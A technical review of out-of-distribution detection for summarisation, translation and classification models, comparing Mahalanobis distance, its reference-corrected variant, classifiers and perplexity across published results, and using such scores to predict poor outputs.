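Swapping the reference is the most direct way to check whether the choice matters, and it doesn't require labelled OOD inputs. One fits the score with two plausible references, such as passages from C4 and requests from other services. Because the two scores have different scales, each needs its own threshold, set on held-out in-domain data to give the same false-alarm rate. Then one runs both versions on a few thousand recent inputs. If the first flags 300 inputs and the second flags 280, with 250 in common, the choice hardly matters. If only 100 are in common, the 380 inputs on which they disagree are worth reading. A rank correlation over all inputs is less informative, because it depends mostly on the order of ordinary inputs that neither version would flag.

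A second check is to remove text that resembles the task from the reference and refit. A modest amount of such text usually does little harm. Suppose the task variance in some direction is 1, the reference variance is 9 and the means are equal. If a tenth of the reference becomes task-like, its variance falls to 8.2 and the direction's weight falls from 0.89 to 0.88. If half becomes task-like, the weight is still 0.8. A large change in the scores after removal would therefore suggest that the reference was too close to the task, as C4 might be for a summariser of patents. Removing text by source, such as all BBC pages for the BBC summariser, is better than removing it by distance to the task Gaussian, because removing the closest texts leaves a hole around the task data that a Gaussian can't represent.

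It also helps to rank recent inputs by MD and by RMD and read those that fall furthest in rank under RMD. Some will be harmless inputs with unusual length or formatting. Others may be garbled or encoded text that is far from both Gaussians, which a separate threshold on plain MD can catch. Inputs like the law sentences would also be in this group, and checking a few of the model's outputs would show whether it handles them well. If they have to be rejected anyway, an MD threshold won't help, because MD was at chance on law. Rejecting them would take a classifier trained on examples of legal text.

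## Detecting shifted inputs in summarisation and translation

Most of the evidence that general-reference RMD detects shifted text comes from Ren and colleagues' 2022 experiments on two models that are now well out of date. The BBC summariser was a fine-tuned PEGASUS model, and the translator was a standard Transformer that they trained on WMT15 English–French data. They compared every OOD test set with held-out in-domain data.

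### Summarisation

Two of the five summarisation test sets contain news. One has articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the other, Newsroom, has articles from 38 publications. The remaining three are far shifts: personal stories from Reddit, forum conversations (ForumSum) and casual dialogues (SAMSum). The division matches the percentage of four-word sequences shared with the training articles, which is 1.4% for unseen BBC articles, 0.9% and 0.7% for the two news sets, and at most 0.3% for the other three.

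| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input binary classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Input nearest neighbours | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.955 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
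| Output binary classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |

For input embeddings, the subtraction raises AUROC by 0.177 on CNN/Daily Mail but by only 0.004 on SAMSum, where MD was already almost perfect. Far shifts still benefit in relative terms. On Reddit stories, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order falls from 2.6% to 0.2%, while on CNN/Daily Mail it only halves, from 35% to 17%.

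An AUROC of 0.828 is still modest in practice. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, RMD would catch about 38% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles at a 5% false-alarm rate, and MD would catch about 14%.

For output embeddings, MD alone reaches 0.944 on CNN/Daily Mail, and the subtraction raises this only to 0.958. Ren and colleagues suggest that MD does well alone because bad summaries, which may be repetitive or irrelevant, look very different from the human-written ones used to fit the Gaussian. A clear example of a bad summary is "All images are copyrighted".

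Perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own output, performs below chance on CNN/Daily Mail. Ren and colleagues also generated ten summaries per article, each with a different random part of the network switched off, and averaged their perplexities. This took ten times as long and hardly helped, reaching 0.497.

### Translation

Over the nine translation test sets in the previous section, subtracting the reference score raises the average AUROC from 0.691 for input MD to 0.843 for input RMD. The largest gain is on Reddit comments, from 0.668 to 0.943. The table shows how the other scores compare.

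| Test set | Input RMD | Input binary classifier | Output MD | Output RMD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (newstest2014) | 0.798 | 0.864 | 0.609 | 0.786 | 0.570 |
| News discussions, development set | 0.866 | 0.904 | 0.733 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| News discussions, test set | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.739 | 0.861 | 0.494 |
| Law | 0.389 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.355 | 0.392 |
| Medical | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.784 | 0.845 | 0.363 |
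| Koran | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.838 | 0.939 | 0.657 |
| IT | 0.959 | 0.928 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.343 |
| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.359 |
| Reddit comments | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.794 | 0.922 | 0.633 |

In translation, RMD improves on MD for both inputs and outputs on every dataset except law. The law data overlaps with the training data, so its OOD label is doubtful. The gains are probably larger than in summarisation because the embeddings of single sentences vary more, and the task and reference data share much of this variation.

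Ren and colleagues write that input scores work better for translation and output scores for summarisation. For translation, this depends on the score used. Input RMD beats output RMD on eight of the nine sets, but by at most 0.034. With plain MD, the output score is better on eight sets, by up to 0.126.

### The binary classifier and nearest neighbours

The strongest alternative to RMD is a binary classifier that uses the same data. On CNN and Daily Mail inputs, the classifier puts 0.3% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 17% for RMD. It also does better on Newsroom and on six of the nine translation sets, though RMD does better on medical, IT and subtitle inputs. These results favour the classifier for someone who only wants to know whether an article comes from the BBC.

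Ren and colleagues reply that RMD distinguishes near shifts from far ones better than the classifier does. In their plot of summarisation scores, the RMD scores for the two news sets lie between those for the BBC articles and the three far shifts, whereas the classifier's scores for the news sets largely overlap with those for the far shifts. This distinction matters for a system that should summarise articles from other publishers but reject dialogues.

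The AUROCs in the table don't show how scores for near shifts compare with scores for far shifts. If in-domain inputs score 0 and far shifts score 100, near shifts get an AUROC of 1 whether they score 10 or 99. An AUROC for near against far shifts would have tested the claim directly, but Ren and colleagues support it only with the plot.

The order of the two news sets gives some indirect support. CNN and Daily Mail articles share more vocabulary and phrases with the BBC training articles than Newsroom articles do, and they are accordingly harder to detect with RMD. The classifier has the opposite order, scoring 0.997 on CNN and Daily Mail and 0.959 on Newsroom, possibly because it responds to traces of web formatting. Some of the Daily Mail articles printed in the paper contain "Scroll down for video" and repeated photo captions. Such traces would be good evidence that the source is different,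 without showing much about how different the text is.

The reply is therefore plausible, but it supports using RMD to measure how far an input has shifted rather than to decide whether it is OOD. Input RMD places near shifts in the middle partly because it fails to separate many of them from BBC articles. Output RMD is a better example of what Ren and colleagues have in mind, since it separates both news sets from BBC articles with an AUROC of about 0.96. A system could also use the classifier to decide whether an input is OOD and RMD to indicate by how much.

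Nearest-neighbour distance generally performs worse than RMD. Ren and colleagues rescaled every embedding to length 1 and measured its distance to the 1,000th closest training example. On inputs, this did better than RMD for CNN and Daily Mail (0.887 against 0.828) but worse for the other four sets. On outputs, it did worse for all five. They took the number 1,000 from earlier work without tuning it, so another value may work better. Finding that value would require examples of the shift, whereas RMD has no comparable setting to tune.

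### A rerun with different results

The experiments in *AP-OOD* repeat much of the 2022 design with newly trained models. They leave out ForumSum because of its retraction. Several baseline scores come out very differently:

| Test set | Score | Ren and colleagues | *AP-OOD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Input MD | 0.651 | 0.690 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Input nearest neighbours | 0.887 | 0.543 |
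| CNN/Daily Mail | Output MD | 0.944 | 0.627 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| IT | Input MD | 0.828 | 0.933 |
| IT | Perplexity | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Subtitles | Perplexity | 0.359 | 0.913 |

Input MD is again weak on other publishers and perplexity again fails there, but the strong result for output MD does not replicate. Part of the difference may come from the data used to fit the output Gaussian. Ren and colleagues used human-written summaries, while *AP-OOD* describes output embeddings as coming from text the model generates. This cannot explain the drop for nearest neighbours on inputs, because inputs involve no summaries. Until someone finds the cause, the advantage of output scores on near shifts is uncertain.

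The case against perplexity is also weaker for translation. Averaged over eight test sets (the nine above without Reddit comments), perplexity reached 0.723 in the rerun, slightly above MD on inputs (0.710) and outputs (0.715). In the 2022 experiments it averaged 0.459 on the same sets. *AP-OOD* attributes perplexity's good result to the fact that a source sentence allows few correct translations, so a spread-out probability distribution suggests a problem, whereas an article allows many good summaries. This plausibly explains why perplexity works better for translation than for summarisation, but not why it did poorly in 2022. One difference between the experiments is that the 2022 translation model trained for 2 million steps and the newer one for 100,000.

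The rerun also shows that AUROC can be a poor guide to detection at a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of BBC articles, input MD caught only 8% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, its AUROC of 0.690 would imply 17%, so the 38% estimated above for RMD may also be too high.

*AP-OOD*'s method did far better, with an AUROC of 0.975, and caught 87% of those articles at the same threshold. It learns which tokens to emphasise for each direction of the embedding space instead of averaging them equally. With the emphasis switched off and one learned direction per dimension, it reduces to MD. It needs no reference data, though adding some helps. On the summariser's inputs, it scored higher than both RMD and the binary classifier at every number of reference examples tested. Averaging may therefore discard much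 of what MD misses on near shifts before any subtraction could recover it.

### Plain distance on other models

In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) tested plain MD, without a reference score, on more tasks. For translation, they used mBART models, which are multilingual encoder–decoders, trained for English–German and English–Russian. The OOD inputs were English sentences with shuffled words, French sentences, speech transcripts in capital letters, and Reddit comments. The table compares MD on encoder embeddings with the length-corrected probability of the model's outputs and with the best of 14 scores from a five-model ensemble. Picking the best score after seeing the results gives the ensemble an advantage.

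| Translator | OOD inputs | MD | Output probability | Best ensemble score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Shuffled words | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| English–German | French | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| English–German | Speech transcripts | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| English–German | Reddit comments | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| English–Russian | Shuffled words | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| English–Russian | French | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
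| English–Russian | Speech transcripts | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| English–Russian | Reddit comments | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

For English–German, MD performs best in every comparison. One French example shows why output probability fails. Given "Son côté humain est ressorti", the model copied the sentence unchanged and assigned the copy a very high probability, while the input's MD score was among the highest.

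For English–Russian, MD performs worse than output probability on three of the four shifts. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge this for French and Reddit, but they describe MD as nearly optimal on speech transcripts for both translators, which is inconsistent with their reported figure of 0.86. Subtracting a reference score might help in these cases, but they did not test RMD.

Their summarisation results are more uniform. They trained BART models on BBC news, emails, film reviews and debate arguments, and tested each model on the other three kinds of text and on shuffled versions of its own. Encoder MD scored at least 0.87 in all 16 tests, while output probability fell as low as 0.22. In question answering, encoder MD ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 and output probability from 0.33 to 0.62. But none of the summarisation tests used another news publisher, so they provide little evidence about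 the near shifts on which RMD gains most.

One variant reduces the embedding to fewer dimensions and fits the covariance in a way that resists outliers. It scored between 0.58 and 0.83 for the BBC summariser's inputs, compared with 0.87 to 1.00 for ordinary MD. This fits the earlier evidence that low-variance directions can be important for far shifts.

The results conflict with those of Ren and colleagues on whether input or output embeddings work better. Encoder MD beat decoder MD in all eight translation tests, for example by 0.92 to 0.67 on French inputs to the English–German model. Neither embedding seems to be consistently better for MD, so it is worth computing both.

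MD is much faster than ensembles. In one translation test, computing the encoder embeddings and their distances took 152 seconds, compared with 834 seconds for generating translations with one model and 9,533 seconds for the ensemble.

### Several clusters, one Gaussian

The clusters that *Rainproof* found in translation embeddings, mentioned in the previous section, are a problem for a single task Gaussian. A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose half the in-domain data cluster around −3 and half around +3, with a variance of 1 within each cluster. The task Gaussian then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. An input at 0, in the gap between the clusters, has an MD of 0 and looks perfectly typical. Subtracting a reference with the same mean and a variance of 20 does not help:

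in the gap: RMD = 0²/10 − 0²/20 = 0

at a cluster centre: RMD = 3²/10 − 3²/20 = 0.45

The input in the gap still looks more in-domain than an input at the centre of a cluster. If we grouped the task data into two clusters and measured the distance to the nearer one, the input in the gap would have an MD of 9. We would then subtract the reference distance as before.

*Rainproof* uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token instead of embeddings. One version measures how far these probabilities are from uniform and averages that distance over the output. Another averages the probabilities and compares the result with the most similar in-domain example. The tests included translation models given a closely related language (such as Catalan instead of Spanish) or a different subject, and a dialogue model given unfamiliar conversations. The last column is for BLOOMZ,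 a large language model discussed below.

| Score | Language shifts | Subject shifts | Dialogue shifts | German for BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MD | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Token probabilities, compared with uniform | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Token probabilities, compared with in-domain examples | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

MD does worse than both alternatives when the subject changes, which is the kind of shift where Ren and colleagues found large gains from subtracting the reference score. The comparison leaves out RMD, so it doesn't show that token probabilities are better than a corrected distance.

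It also does not show how much harm the clusters do. Nearest-neighbour scoring assumes nothing about the number of clusters, so it should clearly beat MD if using a single Gaussian were the main problem. In the *AP-OOD* experiments it did so only on outputs, by about 0.03 on average. On inputs it tied with MD in translation (both 0.710) and was well behind in summarisation (0.804 against 0.884). This is not a clean test, because nearest-neighbour scoring also lacks MD's adjustment for variance and correlation. Still, clusters seem to be one of several weaknesses.

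Reference scores may matter more for broad training sets. The English–Russian translator on which MD did poorly had 62 million training pairs, about ten times as many as the English–German one. A more varied collection would be harder to describe with one Gaussian, though Vazhentsev and colleagues did not check this.

### Decoder-only models

There is little evidence on current language models. In the BLOOMZ test from *Rainproof*, the model translated sentences into English, and German counted as OOD because BLOOMZ's training data did not deliberately include it. Plain MD scored only 0.66. It scored 0.84 on the dialogue shifts, which also involved a decoder-only model, but one specialised in a narrow kind of conversation.

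*AP-OOD* includes a test on Pythia-160M, which is decoder-only but tiny by current standards. Work on larger models mostly uses RMD for something other than detecting shifted inputs. For example, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* describes distance scores as signals of familiarity but studies how they relate to false statements.

Detecting shifted inputs is hard partly because it can be unclear what counts as OOD. A summariser trained only on BBC articles has a clear boundary, but a general assistant is trained in several stages on very broad and often secret data. *AP-OOD* lists these features of training among the obstacles to testing detectors on large models. The boundary is easier to set for a model that serves one application, because the requests the service was built to handle can define the in-domain data. RMD can then use those requests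 as task data even if nobody outside the developer knows what the model was trained on.

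## Pre-trained and fine-tuned embeddings

Pre-training gives a model general features, and fine-tuning adapts them to one task. In their 2021 tests of pooled-class RMD, Ren and colleagues found that subtracting the reference score helped a lot with pre-trained embeddings but usually very little after fine-tuning. They computed the class means from labelled in-domain data in both cases, so only the embeddings changed.

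The text test used CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a dialogue system, and BERT, an early transformer for representing text. The DNA test used a BERT-style model pre-trained on unlabelled sequences from the same DNA dataset. The image test used a vision transformer, with one CIFAR dataset as in-distribution data and the other as OOD data.

| In-domain data | MD, pre-trained | RMD, pre-trained | MD, fine-tuned | RMD, fine-tuned |
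|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.755 | 0.920 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Bacterial DNA | 0.485 | 0.604 | 0.559 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.672 | 0.799 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.849 | 0.897 | 0.999 | 0.988 |

On CLINC150 without fine-tuning, the subtraction reduces the share of pairs in the wrong order from 24.5% to 8.0%. After fine-tuning, the share is 2.1% with MD and 2.4% with RMD. Fine-tuning alone therefore helps more than subtraction alone, and adding subtraction to it gives no further improvement. The same pattern holds for the vision transformer but not for DNA.

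The paper also covers BiT, a convolutional image network. Its CIFAR-100 figures are identical before and after fine-tuning, which is probably a copying error, so they can't be used as evidence. With CIFAR-10 as the in-domain data, the fine-tuned BiT scored 0.946 with MD and 0.949 with RMD.

### What fine-tuning changes

Ren and colleagues conjecture that pre-trained embeddings contain many directions that don't distinguish in-domain inputs from OOD ones, and that fine-tuning removes these directions or makes them informative. They also suggest that a fine-tuned model may already separate the task's specific features from the background, but they didn't test either idea.

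Reducing the variance in uninformative directions would not alone improve detection with MD, because MD divides by the variance. For example, with a 768-dimensional embedding and the 150 intents of CLINC150, pooled-class RMD keeps at most 149 directions and cancels the other 619. If fine-tuning reduced the variance in those 619 directions from 1 to 0.01 for both supported and unsupported requests, each of them would still add 1 to the average MD of both groups.

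If the unsupported requests keep a variance of 0.012, each of the 619 directions adds an average of 1.2 to their MD, compared with 1 for supported requests. The total difference is 124. If the directions are independent and Gaussian, this difference alone gives an AUROC of about 0.98. Low-variance directions also mattered in Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned dialogue system.

Fine-tuning may therefore make noisy directions useful, and pooled-class RMD then discards them. This would explain why RMD is slightly worse than MD in three of the four fine-tuned cases in the table. The loss is small, so the directions RMD keeps must hold nearly enough information on their own.

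The result applies to classifiers. The BBC summariser was also fine-tuned, yet subtracting the distance to C4 clearly improved detection of articles from other publishers. Summarisers are trained without class labels, so there is less reason to expect the tight clusters that make plain MD work well.

### The effect of longer training

The DNA exception may be due more to training than to DNA. For the convolutional network trained from scratch, longer training worsened MD but not RMD. The BERT-style model behaved similarly. Its MD peaked at 0.775 early in fine-tuning, when the model classified 84.0% of new in-domain sequences correctly. By the end, accuracy had risen to 89.8% but MD had fallen to 0.559.

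The early peak is higher than RMD's final 0.720, but finding it requires OOD examples, and the classifier was less accurate at that point. RMD is safer for someone who trains until accuracy stops improving, though on DNA the fine-tuned model's softmax confidence also scored 0.720.

Overfitting is one possible cause. The convolutional network's accuracy rose from 88.6% to 99.96% on its training sequences but was only 85.7% on new ones. A network that fits its training data this closely may cluster those sequences more tightly than new ones from the same classes. The covariance would then be too small for new in-domain sequences, and their MDs would rise towards those of OOD sequences. Subtraction would cancel part of the error, because the pooled covariance would be too small in many of the same directions. Ren and colleagues did not check this. Comparing the average MD of held-out data with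 that of the training data would test it, after allowing for the inflation that a small sample causes.

Accuracy alone does not explain the exception. MD worked very well for the vision transformer, whose 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 was almost the same as the DNA model's.

### New domains and new classes

For text, fine-tuning can also make plain MD worse. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, compared RoBERTa embeddings before and after training the model to classify in-domain texts. They separately considered OOD texts from a different domain, such as film reviews instead of newsgroup posts, and OOD texts from new classes within the same domain, such as news categories absent from the training data.

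| In-domain data | OOD data | MD, pre-trained | MD, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours, pre-trained | Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Seven other datasets | 0.990–1.000 | 0.945–0.981 | 0.988–1.000 | 0.922–0.973 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.967 | 0.865 |
| Some news categories | Other news categories | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.816 | 0.925 |

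The pre-trained model detects changes of domain nearly perfectly without any correction. Its Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance at detecting new categories, and fine-tuning helps a lot there.

The angles between embeddings explain much of this. Before fine-tuning, the centres of two news categories are on average only 3.1 degrees apart, while a typical article lies 9.2 degrees from its own category's centre. The categories overlap almost completely, and unseen categories fall in the same region. After one pass through the training data, the centres are 88.7 degrees apart and a typical article lies 33.9 degrees from its own category's centre. However, texts from another domain often end up between these clusters, closer to the in-domain data than before fine-tuning.

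OOD detection gets worse with more fine-tuning. With newsgroup posts as the in-domain data and sentence pairs from a reasoning test as OOD, one variant of fine-tuning gave an AUROC of 0.955 after one training pass and 0.919 after ten. The pre-trained model gave 1.000 without fine-tuning, but it cannot classify the posts. Training only a final classification layer on top of the unchanged model gave 61% accuracy, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning.

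Uppaal and colleagues did not test RMD. Where the AUROC of pre-trained MD is already close to 1, RMD can improve it very little. Pooled-class RMD could even lower it, because a style difference that affects all classes equally may lie mostly in the directions that RMD cancels. RMD is more promising for new categories, where nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.816 on the same embeddings, so they contained information that MD did not capture. The CLINC150 test also involved new classes within a domain, and the subtraction raised the pre-trained AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920.

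### Combining both sets of embeddings

Since neither kind of embedding works best for every shift, one can use both. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, proposed a score called GNOME that averages the MD from a pre-trained RoBERTa model and the MD from its fine-tuned version. The two distances have different scales, so each is first converted into standard deviations above or below the average for held-out in-domain texts:

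GNOME(x) = ½ [(MD_pre(x) − m_pre) / s_pre + (MD_ft(x) − m_ft) / s_ft]

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each distance. A text that is five standard deviations above average before fine-tuning and one above afterwards scores 3. The table gives the percentage of OOD texts that each score misses when it accepts 95% of in-domain texts, so lower is better.

| In-domain data | OOD data | Pre-trained MD | Fine-tuned MD | GNOME |
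|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 0 | 91 | 0 |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | 2 | 48 | 8 |
| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | 44 | 88 | 53 |
| Wikipedia comments | Tweets | 74 | 96 | 86 |
| News (NewsCategory) | New categories | 90 | 58 | 65 |
| News (AGNews) | New categories | 88 | 64 | 63 |
| Requests (ROSTD) | New intents | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| Requests (CLINC150) | New intents | 73 | 12 | 15 |

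GNOME is usually a little worse than the better of the two distances, but it avoids most of their worst failures. On average it misses 36.5% of OOD texts, compared with 50.3% for pre-trained MD and 57.4% for fine-tuned MD. When the OOD texts come from entirely different tasks, it misses 13%, compared with 18% for pre-trained MD and 32% for fine-tuned MD.

Pre-trained MD does much worse on tweets and Wikipedia comments than on film reviews, which also weakens the claim that pre-trained models detect changes of domain almost perfectly. Film reviews are an easy test because the long ones average 230 tokens and the short ones 19.

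Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested RoBERTa's embeddings while fine-tuning the model to classify short film reviews. As training went on, it became harder to recover a sentence's length from the embeddings, or to tell whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and detection of long reviews also got worse. Averaging the MDs of five fine-tuned models did not help, since they still missed 81% of texts from new domains. GNOME's gain therefore comes from the pre-trained features, not simply from using more models. However, it requires running a second model on every input.

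These results use the vector of a special token at the start of the text as the embedding. With the average of all the token vectors in the last layer instead, pre-trained MD missed fewer texts from new classes (56%, down from 71%) but more from new domains (36%, up from 30%). Part of its weakness on new classes therefore comes from the choice of vector.

Chen and colleagues also did not test RMD. One could replace either distance in GNOME with its relative version, and the pre-trained distance seems the better one to try first, given the CLINC150 result.

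### Larger pre-trained language models

These experiments used small models, and it is unclear how far the results carry over to current ones. Before fine-tuning, a larger RoBERTa model tested by Chen and colleagues missed 59% of texts from new domains, while the standard one missed 30%. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) found that detection instead improved with size in Qwen3, a more recent family of language models, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

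One study fitted a single Gaussian to the in-domain embeddings without using class labels, and compared its MD with ReSCOPED, a detector that trains a small diffusion model on the same embeddings. With BERT, ReSCOPED did better on CLINC150 and MD did better on film reviews. With the largest Qwen3 model, the two methods performed almost equally well.

Barkley and colleagues provide no direct evidence on RMD, because neither score subtracts a reference distance. Their setting also rules out the pooled-class version, which needs class labels. Still, if a more elaborate detector stops being useful as models improve, a reference correction might too. A fair test would subtract the distance to general text, using the same Qwen3 embeddings.

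### Normalising the embeddings instead

Recent work on images tests RMD against a simpler correction, which rescales every embedding to length 1. The table shows the percentage of OOD images missed when the detector accepts 95% of in-domain images, averaged over the same five OOD datasets. The last two rows split the 22 models of Janiak and colleagues by whether they had been trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which were the in-domain data.

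| Models | MD | RMD | Normalised MD | Normalised RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Hein, 44 ImageNet classifiers | 42.5 | 41.8 | 34.9 | 38.9 |
| Janiak and colleagues, 17 models trained on the categories | 38.9 | 38.2 | 37.1 | 37.2 |
| Janiak and colleagues, 5 models not trained on them | 48.1 | 39.0 | 43.4 | 39.0 |

Normalising makes the subtraction unnecessary for models already trained on the task. In Müller and Hein's results, the subtraction helps 29 of the 44 models without normalisation but only 8 with it. With normalisation, the subtraction worsens the average by four points, although four convolutional networks account for nearly half of that difference.

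Their explanation is that MD partly measures embedding length. In one model, images with short embeddings received low distances whether they were in-domain or OOD. Plain-coloured images often have short embeddings, so MD can fail on inputs that look easy. On that type of network, it failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, and normalising the embeddings fixed all ten. Where lengths already vary about as much as a Gaussian predicts, neither normalising nor RMD is needed. One such vision transformer missed 25.7% of OOD images with plain MD, 28.3% after normalising and 30.8% with RMD.

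For models not trained on the task, the subtraction still helps after normalising, reducing the average from 43.4% to 39.0%. A vision transformer trained on a larger set of ImageNet categories missed 53.2% with MD, 57.7% with normalised MD and 39.8% with RMD. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 categories, the same model missed 35.7% with MD and 37.6% with RMD. As on CLINC150, RMD improved on MD before fine-tuning but not after.

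However, this comparison covers only five models, and one of them, DINOv2, shows the opposite pattern. It was trained on unlabelled images and missed 33.8% with MD and 41.4% with RMD. The two studies may also normalise differently. Müller and Hein rescale the original embeddings, whereas Janiak and colleagues describe rescaling them after adjusting for the covariance.

Janiak and colleagues also tried to predict detection performance from in-domain data alone. They multiplied the number of directions in which neighbouring embeddings spread by the rate at which the within-class variances decline from largest to smallest. Models with a lower product tended to detect OOD images better with both MD and RMD. Fine-tuning can change both quantities, which may be why the same detection score works so differently on two versions of one model.

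Another approach is to drop the directions that a pre-trained model barely uses for the task. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) keeps only the highest-variance directions that together account for 95% or 99% of the within-class variance. Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested this on three image models without fine-tuning. On near shifts, the AUROC was 0.003 to 0.031 higher than with plain MD. On far shifts from ImageNet, the gains were larger, for example from 0.828 to 0.906. They did not test RMD, so it is unknown whether dropping directions could replace the subtraction.

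Applying these findings to text is an inference. The CLINC150 result suggests that the effect of fine-tuning carries over, but normalisation could behave differently when an embedding is an average of token vectors. Averaging over fewer tokens leaves more random variation, so short texts tend to have embeddings with larger norms. Normalising would remove some of this length effect, which is useful if length is irrelevant to the task but harmful if unusual length is part of the shift.

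## Using the score to predict wrong or poor outputs

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a bad output. Human raters gave the BBC summariser's output an average of 3.5 out of 5 for BBC articles and 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail articles. A system that rejected every article from another publisher would throw away many summaries that are almost as good as its usual ones. Ren and colleagues (2022) therefore also tried to predict the quality of each output. In their method, which they call selective generation, the system hides the text or switches the feature off when the predicted quality is too low.

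Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets. Three workers rated each summary, and the median rating was its score. Summaries of Reddit stories averaged 2.3, and summaries of SAMSum dialogues averaged 1.9. Ren and colleagues measured translation quality automatically with BLEURT, using 1,000 sentence pairs from each test set.

### Ranking datasets and ranking outputs

The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and the human quality ratings. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. A positive value here means that a higher OOD score or perplexity goes with a lower human rating. The last column pools the 400 summaries.

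| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit stories | SAMSum | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output MD | 0.106 | −0.055 | 0.202 | 0.352 | 0.384 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output RMD combined | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

On the pooled summaries, output RMD predicts quality better than perplexity does. But among the BBC summaries alone, its correlation with quality is only 0.053, and with 100 summaries, correlations up to about 0.13 often arise by chance. So there is no good evidence that output RMD distinguishes good summaries of BBC articles from bad ones.

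A score can do well on pooled data while failing within every dataset. Suppose two in-domain summaries have ratings of 5 and 4 and OOD scores of 11 and 10, and two shifted summaries have ratings of 2 and 1 and OOD scores of 30 and 29. In both datasets the better summary has the higher OOD score, which is the wrong order. But the four pairs that mix the datasets are all in the right order, so the pooled tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

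In the actual test, three quarters of all pairs combine examples from two datasets. If we ignore ties, these pairs account for about 98% of the pooled correlation for input RMD and 88% for both output RMD and perplexity. A pooled correlation therefore makes any score that differs between good and bad datasets look better than it is.

The translation results show the same thing more clearly. The model translates some of the ten test sets much better than others, and input RMD is mostly higher on the ones it translates worse. In 39 of the 45 pairs of test sets, the one with the lower BLEURT score is also the one that input RMD separates more easily from in-domain data, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.73. Within a single test set, however, the correlation between input RMD and BLEURT averages only 0.07.

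Output RMD does give some information about the quality of individual summaries once the data have shifted. Its correlation with the ratings is 0.214 among Reddit stories and 0.314 among dialogues, where perplexity has almost none. This may be because the summariser sometimes fails completely on such inputs and produces text very unlike a BBC journalist's summary.

The subtraction contributes little to the pooled result for summaries, since output MD reaches a correlation of 0.384 without it. It helps more on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the correlation rises from −0.055 to 0.177. For translation, subtracting the reference distance raises input MD's pooled correlation with BLEURT from almost zero (0.007) to 0.195. Perplexity still does better, with a pooled correlation of 0.286 and a higher correlation than input RMD on every individual test set.

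### Combining distance with perplexity

Perplexity predicts poor outputs best on familiar inputs, where RMD helps little, and RMD predicts them best when inputs come from several sources. Ren and colleagues relate this to two kinds of uncertainty. Perplexity reflects ambiguity in the task, as when an article has many possible summaries, and distance reflects a lack of similar training data.

Perplexity and RMD have different scales, so the combined score adds their percentile ranks among the test outputs. A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for RMD gets 110, and one at the 60th and 30th gets 90. The system would hide the first summary before the second.

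Summing the ranks of perplexity and output RMD gives a pooled correlation of 0.415. The sum is almost as good as perplexity on BBC articles, and on CNN and Daily Mail articles its correlation is 0.350, nearly double that of either score alone. On dialogues it is worse than output RMD because perplexity adds mostly noise. For translation, summing the ranks of perplexity and input RMD raises the pooled correlation from 0.286 to 0.361.

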